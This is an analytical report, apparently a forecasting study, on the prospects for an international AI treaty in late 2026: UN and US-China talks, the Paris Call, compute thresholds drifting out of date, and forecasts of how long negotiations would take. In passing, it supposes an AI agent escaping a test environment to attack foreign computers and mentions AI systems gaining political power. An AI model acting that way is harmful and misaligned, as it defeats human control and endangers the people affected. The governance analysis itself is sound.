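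The dialogue widened participation. Guterres said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in a discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a republished UN News report. These countries could eventually supply many of the votes for a negotiating mandate, but not the consent of the United States or China, where most frontier AI development takes place.

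A treaty can follow a scientific panel within a few years. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and states adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. But this is only one case, and the convention set no binding emission targets. The AI panel's warning puts the subject on the agenda but doesn't settle who would have to accept limits.

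### Guterres's one-year call

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close, Guterres called on UN members to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He urged them to develop it within a year (by November 2027), with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

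Guterres suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Express Tribune. A treaty could include all of these, but so could voluntary guidelines, and he did not ask for a binding framework in any of the remarks reported from the summit. He has been more explicit about autonomous weapons, and in Bridgetown he repeated his support for a ban.

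Only states can adopt a negotiating mandate, so a call by the Secretary-General does not amount to one. After Covid-19, states took 21 months to adopt a mandate. Guterres's successor will also have to pursue the idea. A non-binding framework by November 2027 is possible if governments start soon. A treaty by then would require much faster negotiations than average, and governments have not yet negotiated a draft to work from.

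The summit created no legal obligations. Its Bridgetown Call to Action mostly asks governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had issued a separate appeal, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep such models under human control.

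Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to foreign AI models in an emergency, Mottley said yes and argued that it should be a condition of buying them. Small states could set such conditions without waiting for a treaty. Barbados alone has little leverage over a frontier developer, but a large group of buyers could have more. These conditions would bind developers through contracts and national law, so they would not count as an international agreement unless governments also made one with each other.

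### The US-China talks up to September

The United States and China have talked about AI at all three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026. Their only earlier official session on AI was in Geneva in May 2024. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former US officials told Chow that such talks could show Washington how far Chinese AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable. That gives the US government a reason to talk even if it doesn't want an agreement, so the talks are weak evidence that a treaty is coming.

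China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before the next summit and described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 September. That morning, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), an Associated Press story. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. But at the White House later that day, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

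At the summit, the two governments still set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They issued separate texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would take place "in November 2026".

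The difference in names matters less than it seems, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as his own name for AI in general, while researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The two governments have therefore not published a common description of what their dialogue covers.

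### The dialogue due in November

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing AI at a dialogue in Shenzhen and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

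It is unclear whether the November session took place or the governments postponed it. On 17 November EconoTimes still described it as due. China's official account of the leaders' meeting two days later mentions no session of the dialogue and no result from one. Forecasters can count the September announcement, but they should not yet assume that the dialogue has produced anything.

So far the US and Chinese governments have announced a way to send warnings, but no duty to send them. The missing details matter because, as the Chernobyl accident showed, a channel helps only if both sides know what to report. If an AI agent escaped from a test environment in an American laboratory and attacked computers in China, the US government would need to know whether that was serious enough for an alert.

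### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. China's state news agency reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) that Xi told Trump the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and ensure AI always stays under human control.

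Trump told the APEC leaders that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and needed care.

Trump took a softer line in an interview with NBC the same day, saying that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. Trump had also claimed in September that China shared his wish to leave AI alone, which was hard to reconcile with what Xi said that day. His remark to NBC is therefore weak evidence of an agreement and no evidence of a binding one.

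Trump's two positions on 19 November may be compatible, since a president can oppose rules made by an international organisation and still accept a limited arrangement with one rival. If that is his view, the bilateral talks have better prospects than the UN framework, at least while he is in office. Xi's statements are more consistent. He has called for human control and coordination, but in terms too general to show whether China would accept inspections or a cap on its own training.

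Economic rivalry complicates the talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US government announced further limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to test the improvement in relations. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily collapse too. The two presidents' next meeting is due in December, when Miami hosts the Group of 20.

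### The Paris Call

A third approach includes companies as well as governments. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that signers promise outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

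Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. More governments may have joined by then, or Macron may have counted differently.

The Paris Call is a political commitment for the governments that signed it, and the companies' signatures do not make it a treaty, since companies are not parties to treaties. Two leading American developers signed it, though the US government did not. Companies do not need to wait for ratification to keep the promise, and dropping it would not break international law. The words "where appropriate" also let each signer decide when outside testing is needed.

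Macron wants to make agreement to the principles a condition of market access. That would require legislation, and it would work best in a market that developers could not afford to leave, such as the European Union. The condition might then affect American and Chinese companies even if their governments never signed anything.

### Fast texts and weak duties

The table compares the main results. Times run from the preparatory committee to signature for the Council of Europe convention, from the Global Digital Compact to the first dialogue for the UN process, and from the May summit to the September announcement for the US-China talks.

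| Result | Time taken | Legal status | What it asks for | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 5 years | Binding on its parties once in force | Protection of human rights, with exceptions for defence and most research | US signed, China did not take part |
| UN panel and dialogue | 21 months | Political | Scientific advice and discussion | Open to both |
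| US-China dialogue and incident channel | 4 months | Political | Exchange of views and a means of sending alerts | Both agreed |
| Paris Call | Unclear | Political | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts | Neither signed |

The United States and China reached their joint commitment quickly, but it requires little of them. Both had endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. The Council of Europe treaty, the only binding text, took the longest and does not cover most frontier development or include China. No government has yet signed a binding agreement that limits the training of frontier AI.

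Four results are too few to prove a rule, and the pattern has two possible explanations. The leading AI powers may join only texts that are already weak, or their presence in the negotiations may weaken the texts. The Council of Europe talks offer some support for the second explanation, since the United States took part and opposed automatic coverage of companies. So does the CCW conference in November, where supporters of a treaty gave up their strongest wording to keep Russia's agreement. If the second explanation is right, bringing the United States and China into a negotiation early would make it more relevant to frontier AI but reduce what it could achieve.

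Fast AI progress seems to have helped produce some of these texts. The US-China announcement in September followed weeks of calls for stricter AI regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. But both governments also wanted a successful summit and a longer trade truce, so it is hard to say how much concern about AI contributed. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw AI as a shared risk for the two countries but expected them to keep competing.

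The incident channel could probably become binding sooner than any of the other political commitments. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their crisis hotline through a memorandum that took effect on the day they signed it, 20 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A similar US-China agreement could define a reportable AI incident and oblige each side to warn the other. It would be much easier to accept than a cap on training because it would not require either country to slow down. Forecasters should therefore give a higher probability to a binding US-China AI agreement of any kind than to one that limits frontier development.

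## The gap between the pace of AI and the pace of lawmaking

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, helped establish the term in a 2011 book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that the gap exists because many laws assume technology will stay roughly as it was when legislators wrote them, and because legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower at revising the rules. The fall in new multilateral treaties since 2000 suggests that international law has slowed too.

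The British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can control it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Faster lawmaking would not fully solve this, because a government that acted early would still have to guess which rules it needed.

Fast AI progress has opposing effects on bargaining, and it can also make a treaty out of date before it takes effect. How serious this problem is depends on how fast AI advances, how long negotiations last and what the rules cover.

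### How fast AI is advancing

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best. Scores have risen faster since developers added reasoning to their models in late 2024, and the new record was above even that faster trend. Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point.

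*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method behind the index. Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and assumed that a model scores 50% when the two are equal and that scores follow an S-shaped curve around that point. They fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To make these units easier to interpret, they also converted them into the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long people need for the same work. That length doubled about every five months.

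Progress may have sped up again since then. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

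The doubling also describes only one company. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, when Anthropic's did not. On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, at different times, and the best models overall did not speed up twice. Anthropic's gain might then be a late benefit from training models to reason, and AI doing research would explain less of it.

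Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration, and he thinks AI could be improving itself largely without human help within a year. For planning a treaty among several countries, the figure for all developers is more relevant today, but it could rise quickly if other companies repeat Anthropic's experience.

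### How long the EU AI Act took

The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented case of AI developments outpacing a major AI law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law a little over three years later.

| Date | Months since proposal | Stage of the act | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 0 | Commission proposes the act | GPT-3 is ten months old |
| December 2022 | 20 | Governments agree on their position | ChatGPT came out the week before |
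| June 2023 | 26 | European Parliament adopts its position | GPT-4 is three months old |
| December 2023 | 32 | Negotiators agree on the main terms | Google has just announced Gemini |
| August 2024 | 39 | Act enters into force | First reasoning model comes out a month later |
| August 2025 | 51 | Rules for general-purpose models start to apply | GPT-5 comes out the same week |

The original proposal sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Governments had begun to add such rules before ChatGPT appeared, but negotiators wrote most of the detailed duties afterwards. The slow procedure helped in one respect, because if the EU had finished the act in 18 months, it would have had to reopen the text almost immediately.

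AI kept improving while developers waited for the new rules to apply. In the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, estimated capability rose from 1.60 to 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale. Their conversion implies that AI went from completing tasks that take people about four minutes to completing tasks that take about three hours. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

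The EU is probably better placed to make law quickly than countries negotiating a treaty. It has permanent institutions for making law, a majority of its governments can outvote the rest, and the AI Act applies in every member state without ratification. An AI treaty between the United States and China would have none of these advantages, although it would have far fewer parties.

### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

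Rules based on computing power are especially exposed to fast progress, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly this happens with a simple equation:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the number of operations used to train it, and *b* is the quality of the training method. The constant *k* measures how much capability rises with computing power. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because within each generation Meta had trained models of different sizes in the same way. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

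This estimate is very uncertain. The yearly factor is 4, 5 or 20, depending on which LLaMA generation supplies *k*, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Ho and colleagues distrusted the figure of 20 but had no strong reason to drop it. Their central estimate was 9 when they looked at the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable models. Older work gave a lower rate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a factor of 3 a year, near the top of the range it gave for image recognition, game-playing and language.

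If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a compute threshold has to fall from *T* to *T*/*g*^*t* after *t* years to keep covering models of that capability. The table shows how far the threshold would have to fall over negotiations of different lengths, using the three central estimates.

| Length of negotiation | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 9 times a year |
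|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Chernobyl conventions) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 2.9 years (Simonelli's mean) | 24 | 180 | 590 |
| 4 years | 81 | about 1,300 | about 6,600 |
| 5 years (Council of Europe convention) | 243 | about 7,800 | about 59,000 |

Suppose governments decide that models trained with 10^24 operations are dangerous, write that threshold into a draft treaty and negotiate for four years. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, developers could then build an equally capable model with about 8 × 10^20 operations. The treaty would not cover models trained with up to about a thousand times the computing power needed to make them dangerous.

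The example is somewhat unfair to negotiators, who don't have to choose the number at the start. They could agree on how the threshold works and leave the figure blank until the last session. That would reduce the drift during the talks, but not during ratification. The needed compute would fall about thirtyfold over KEI's median of 1.9 years between agreement and entry into force. Leaving the most important number until last could also stall the talks, as has happened with the pandemic annex.

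A fixed threshold still catches the largest training runs, and it catches more models each year as developers spend more on computing power. An old threshold may therefore be enough for a government that only wants to watch the leading developers. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, 10^25 operations, works partly in this way. Negotiators settled on it in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model with the same capability would have needed about 19 times less compute by the time the rules started to apply. The biggest new models were still above the threshold.

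Holding computing power constant wouldn't stop progress either. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 when computing power also grows. On those figures, a perfectly enforced cap on computing power would slow progress by a little under half if research on methods continued at the same pace.

Hardware improves as well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year, and notes that monitoring would have to cover more computing power over time, or a large amount from the start, to catch the training of models of a given capability. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from better methods, this would make training a given model about 3,700 times cheaper after four years. Roodman (2026) measured a related trend in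 *The plunging price of thought*. On five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. These trends bring more countries and companies within reach of abilities that only the leading developers had a few years earlier, so a treaty that starts with two countries may soon need others.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft agreement

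The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require members to ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Other runs above 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need no permission.

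Scher and colleagues set the draft's limit at 10^24 partly to leave a margin. The limit was a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which they considered close to the best model in August 2025. They assumed that better methods would reduce the compute needed to train an equally good model threefold each year, which would use up the margin in twelve months. At sixfold a year, it would take a little over seven months. Sixteen months have now passed, so on either estimate a developer could train a better model than DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the limit. Governments that adopted the text today would need a lower limit to achieve what Scher and colleagues intended.

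The lower limit would fail later but more seriously. The threshold for the ban is a hundred times the threshold for monitoring. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a run too small to need approval could produce a model as capable as the ones originally banned after about two and a half years. At threefold a year, it would take just over four years.

The draft also lets anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips (a standard AI processor) outside monitored sites. These would cost about $500,000 and take two years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, which makes cheating impractical now. After four years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in under 14 hours.

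Scher and colleagues expected this problem, so their draft bans both large training runs and research that would make training more efficient. Above the monitoring limit, developers could use only methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban, members would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, which they think would be wrong and might be impossible. They also worry about sudden breakthroughs. One earlier study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step, equal to about two years of normal progress.

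A research ban would apply only after the treaty took effect, so it wouldn't prevent drift during the negotiations. It would probably also lengthen them, since governments would have to accept monitoring of scientists as well as computers. The draft has no end date, which should add further delay under Fearon's model. Members must also find and register all their larger chip clusters within 120 days of entry into force, which gets harder every year. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. If that continued through four years of talks, inspectors would have about 39 times as much new capacity to track each quarter.

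The draft would allow the thresholds to be changed quickly, at least temporarily. A technical body would test models trained within the limits to check whether the thresholds were still right. If waiting would be a security risk, the body's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

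Scher and colleagues see the veto as protection against pressure to weaken the rules, because neither country could raise a threshold alone. But either country could also block a reduction, and a threshold that stays the same allows more capable models every year. A government that wanted looser limits could get them by refusing any change. Negotiators could prevent this by writing in a yearly reduction that applied unless both countries voted to stop it. The rate of AI progress is so uncertain, though, that a fixed schedule might soon be far too strict or too lenient.

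### Ways to keep an agreement up to date

A framework convention lets governments start before they know exactly what to regulate, which also helps with Collingridge's dilemma. But each protocol is a new treaty that states must negotiate and ratify. The ozone protocol followed its framework after two years. At the current central estimate, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall 36-fold in that time. The 1992 climate convention is a less encouraging precedent, since its first protocol with binding emission targets took effect only in 2005. The hybrid that Villalobos and Maas favour would impose some specific duties without waiting for a protocol.

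Governments can avoid repeated ratification by putting numbers in an annex and agreeing in advance on how to change them. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten the limits on gases it already covers, and the result binds all of them. Adding a new gas still requires an amendment, which each state must ratify. The Chemical Weapons Convention also makes technical changes easier to adopt than amendments.

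Proposals for AI differ on how often members should use such a procedure. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for members to review the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest intervals as short as a couple of months. At a rate of sixfold a year, a threshold would be off by a factor of six after a year but by only about a third after two months.

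The drawback is that a state accepts future rules without knowing what they will be. MIRI's draft goes unusually far because even amendments to the main text would take effect once the governing council agreed, so the United States and China could change every other member's obligations. Other governments could make suggestions, but the council could reject them. Many would hesitate to join on those terms, and national parliaments might object to losing their vote. Such a procedure could therefore lengthen negotiations, even though it saves time once an agreement is in force.

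States can also save time by applying a treaty provisionally. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows them to agree to follow a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. Governments applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way for almost half a century. For an AI treaty, provisional application could remove most of the wait between signature and entry into force, but it wouldn't shorten the negotiations.

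Governments also have reason to be careful about applying treaties provisionally. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos under an energy treaty that Russia had applied provisionally but never ratified. A state might more readily accept provisional application of a duty to report AI incidents than of a ban on training, because it could stop reporting later but could not recover the time lost to a training ban.

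The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 would take effect in the usual way, but members would have to pause AI development only if auditors found the risk unacceptable. This might make agreement easier, because a government that considers the danger remote would expect never to have to pause. A condition based on risk also doesn't become outdated as a fixed compute threshold does. However, a compute threshold would still determine which models are audited, so members would have to keep lowering it to cover the models that need auditing.

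It is harder to decide when the condition is met. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests of AI models are immature, and that small changes in wording can alter the results. They cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests tests designed to convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could build a biological weapon with a model's help. If governments did not agree on the tests beforehand, they would have the same argument about a pause that they now have about a treaty, with less time to settle it.

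The most speculative remedy would use AI itself. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that obey their government's instructions unless an instruction would break a designated treaty. Two governments could agree, for example, that their agents would refuse to attack each other's critical infrastructure. Because the agents would be built to follow the treaty's text, officials would not have to catch each violation afterwards. If members changed the text, they could in principle update every agent within days. The agents would interpret the treaty under either the general rules of the Vienna Convention or special rules, with a tribunal for disputes.

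AI agents that follow treaties could make a state's promises about how it uses AI more credible. Such promises are otherwise hard to believe, since monitoring how a rival uses AI might expose its secrets. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private companies for later work. It also depends on solving technical, legal and political problems that nobody has solved yet. Each government would need proof that its rival's agents followed the treaty and that the rival had no unrestricted agents. Inspecting the agents closely enough to prove this might reveal as much as ordinary monitoring would. Treaty-following agents would constrain how states use AI but would not limit how powerful a model anyone may train.

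### Rules about conduct and harm

Some lawyers think the gap between law and technology is overstated. A law against fraud doesn't need rewriting each time someone invents a new way to defraud people. A treaty that forbids certain uses of AI, or holds states responsible for certain harms, could likewise stay useful even if the technology changed completely.

The EU AI Act offers some support for the idea that rules on conduct last better than rules that depend on how companies build AI. The 2021 proposal banned practices such as manipulating people in harmful ways and scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Negotiators changed the details and added more bans, but the original bans kept their purpose after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. To deal with the general-purpose models that appeared during the talks, negotiators mainly had to add rules about the models themselves.

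Weapons treaties show a similar difference. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans lasers designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on their power, so better lasers have not made it obsolete. A numerical limit can also last if it measures the effect being restricted. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap still meant the same thing when the treaty entered into force in 1990, because a kiloton measures the force of an explosion. A compute threshold measures the computation used to train a model, and what a model can do with a given amount of training compute changes every year.

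It would be better to regulate what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer that, but they use compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. That definition won't go out of date, but inspectors would need to act before a system met it. Rules about harm work best when a government can respond after something goes wrong, but people who want limits on frontier AI mostly fear irreversible harm.

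The pacing problem therefore affects some kinds of AI agreement much more than others. The Council of Europe convention is mostly about protecting rights, so its text has dated little during the long wait for ratifications. The elements that CCW members accepted for autonomous weapons concern human command and the limits of an operation, and they should also date slowly, which weakens the US argument that a treaty on those weapons would be too hard to update. For an agreement that limits the training of frontier AI, the problem is serious at any plausible rate of progress. Negotiators would need a way to revise the training threshold at least yearly, and the United States and China would have to trust that procedure before either knew what thresholds it would produce.

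## Forecasts by analysts and on prediction platforms

Several analysts and forecasting groups have tried to estimate how long AI treaty talks would take, which affects how far a compute threshold drifts in the meantime. Oliver Guest made probably the most detailed attempt, in a 2023 project for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He expected the United States and China to sign an agreement on AI training about four years after leaders and the public in both countries became seriously alarmed. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, gave a 26% chance that both countries would sign an AI treaty before 2030.

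### Guest's estimate of four years

Guest forecast an agreement he named CHARTS. Its members would ban training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI systems with aims their developers didn't intend. They would judge the danger partly by the computing power used, check compliance through records kept on the chips and visits to data centres, and keep AI chips away from countries outside the agreement. This is close to the most demanding kind of agreement on frontier AI, except that it would not have to be a treaty. Guest thought it at least 40% likely that the two countries would begin with something less formal.

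He started from the average duration of five kinds of past agreement and gave each kind a weight.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean duration (years) | Contribution (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
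| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | 4.54 |

The nuclear safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but account for about two-fifths of the 4.5-year average. The other contributions add up to 2.66 years, and dividing that by their combined weight of 80% gives an average of 3.3 years without the safeguards agreements.

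One could reasonably leave out the safeguards agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each member without nuclear weapons to conclude one with the IAEA, so that the agency can verify that the country is complying. Guest's figure runs from the day a country joined the treaty to the day its safeguards agreement took effect, whereas the other four figures stop at signature. These countries had also already accepted inspections in principle, so they weren't bargaining with a rival over whether to have any. But this is the only class made up entirely of agreements about inspections, and an AI agreement would need inspection rules too.

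The table's five rows also provide less than five rows' worth of independent evidence. Simonelli's dataset gets half the weight, and the security agreements in the fifth row are also counted in the fourth. Guest acknowledged the overlap and was cautious about the range of 2.1 to 9.4 years that his weighted data produced. He also corrected the durations after publication, because he had first pasted in the maximum for each class instead of the mean.

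He then shortened the average from 4.5 years to about four, with a 90% interval of two to eight, mainly because he thought governments afraid of a catastrophe would hurry. He made the adjustment small because even frightened governments might go slowly while they learned which safety measures worked. But if 3.3 years is the better average, his estimate of four years is an upward adjustment, and he would need to explain why AI talks would be slower than past ones. Possible reasons are the stakes and the difficulty of verification.

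Guest counts the four years from what he calls a risk awareness moment, after which concern about extreme AI risk makes extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. Alarm can build gradually, so no accident is needed. He expected formal talks to begin within months of that moment. A delay like the one before the pandemic talks would add more than a year to his estimate.

The estimate also applies only if governments respond by negotiating seriously. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%. He gave a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would agree informally on what they wanted from China, and a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow, which multiply to 42%. He assumed for both figures that the alarm had reached leaders and the public in both countries and that advocates were pushing hard for an agreement.

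Guest could find no data on how often proposed agreements succeed, so he estimated the 60% and the 70% by weighing considerations for and against. Leaders who took the danger seriously would see the agreement as a good way to reduce it, but they might distrust China, dislike inspections or want to keep their military options open. Once the American side had settled its position, many obstacles would be gone, though the two sides could still fail to agree on verification.

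Guest gave a 70% chance that the agreement would be either fully in force or mostly followed informally within six months of signature. Treaties usually take much longer to take effect, but informal compliance is easier to achieve. A government that feared a catastrophe could stop large training runs on the day it signed, as long as it believed its rival was doing the same.

### The Bristol study of whether there is enough time

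Guest did not estimate whether four years would be soon enough. A researcher at the Bristol AI Safety Centre did so in a follow-up study, also in 2023, and put the chance of having enough time at "at least" 40%.

The study looked only at policymakers because the researcher found the evidence on the influence of public opinion too mixed to use. It estimated a 44% chance that American policymakers were already having a risk awareness moment in 2023. For Chinese policymakers, it gave 54% in the summary and 57% in the main text. If the moment had not yet come, the study put the chance of it coming by 2026 at 60%. The researcher did not combine the American figures, but together they imply a chance of about 78% by 2026 (44% + 56% × 60% = 77.6%).

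The study used Guest's figure of four years for the length of talks, though the researcher had first guessed one or two. Setting up inspections would take another six to twelve months, or perhaps one to three months with good preparation.

The study then described three ways an agreement could come too late. AI might become so efficient that controls on chips no longer restrained it, AI systems might gain political power, or economies might come to depend on AI so heavily that governments could no longer restrict it. The researcher thought the third was the most likely to happen before "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth above 20% a year. The researcher gave it a 60–80% chance and expected it about two years before such AI arrived. The study cited a review of forecasts that put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2045.

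The "at least 40%" is a best guess, but the inputs can be used for a rough calculation. If a moment comes in 2026, followed by four years of talks and up to a year of preparation, inspections would be working by about 2031. Transformative AI would then have to arrive after 2033 to leave the two-year margin. A straight line between the review's two dates gives about a 74% chance of that. Multiplying this by the 78% chance of a moment by 2026 gives 58%, so the researcher's figure is cautious on its own assumptions.

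Those assumptions may now be too optimistic. The study's AI timelines date from 2023, before most of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured. If transformative AI arrived in 2032, the two-year margin would move the deadline to 2030, and an agreement on Guest's median schedule would just miss it. Having adequate time also doesn't mean that governments would use it. Multiplying the study's 40% by Guest's 40% chance of serious talks gives only about 16%.

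Almost every step involves intuition. The researcher set the chances for policymakers by weighting lists of considerations in an online tool, and openly used intuition to estimate the delay before the first inspection. The intervals around the results, such as 35% to 53% for American policymakers in 2023, are narrower than this method justifies.

### Whether autumn 2026 was a risk awareness moment

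By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the Washington summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the summit, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year.

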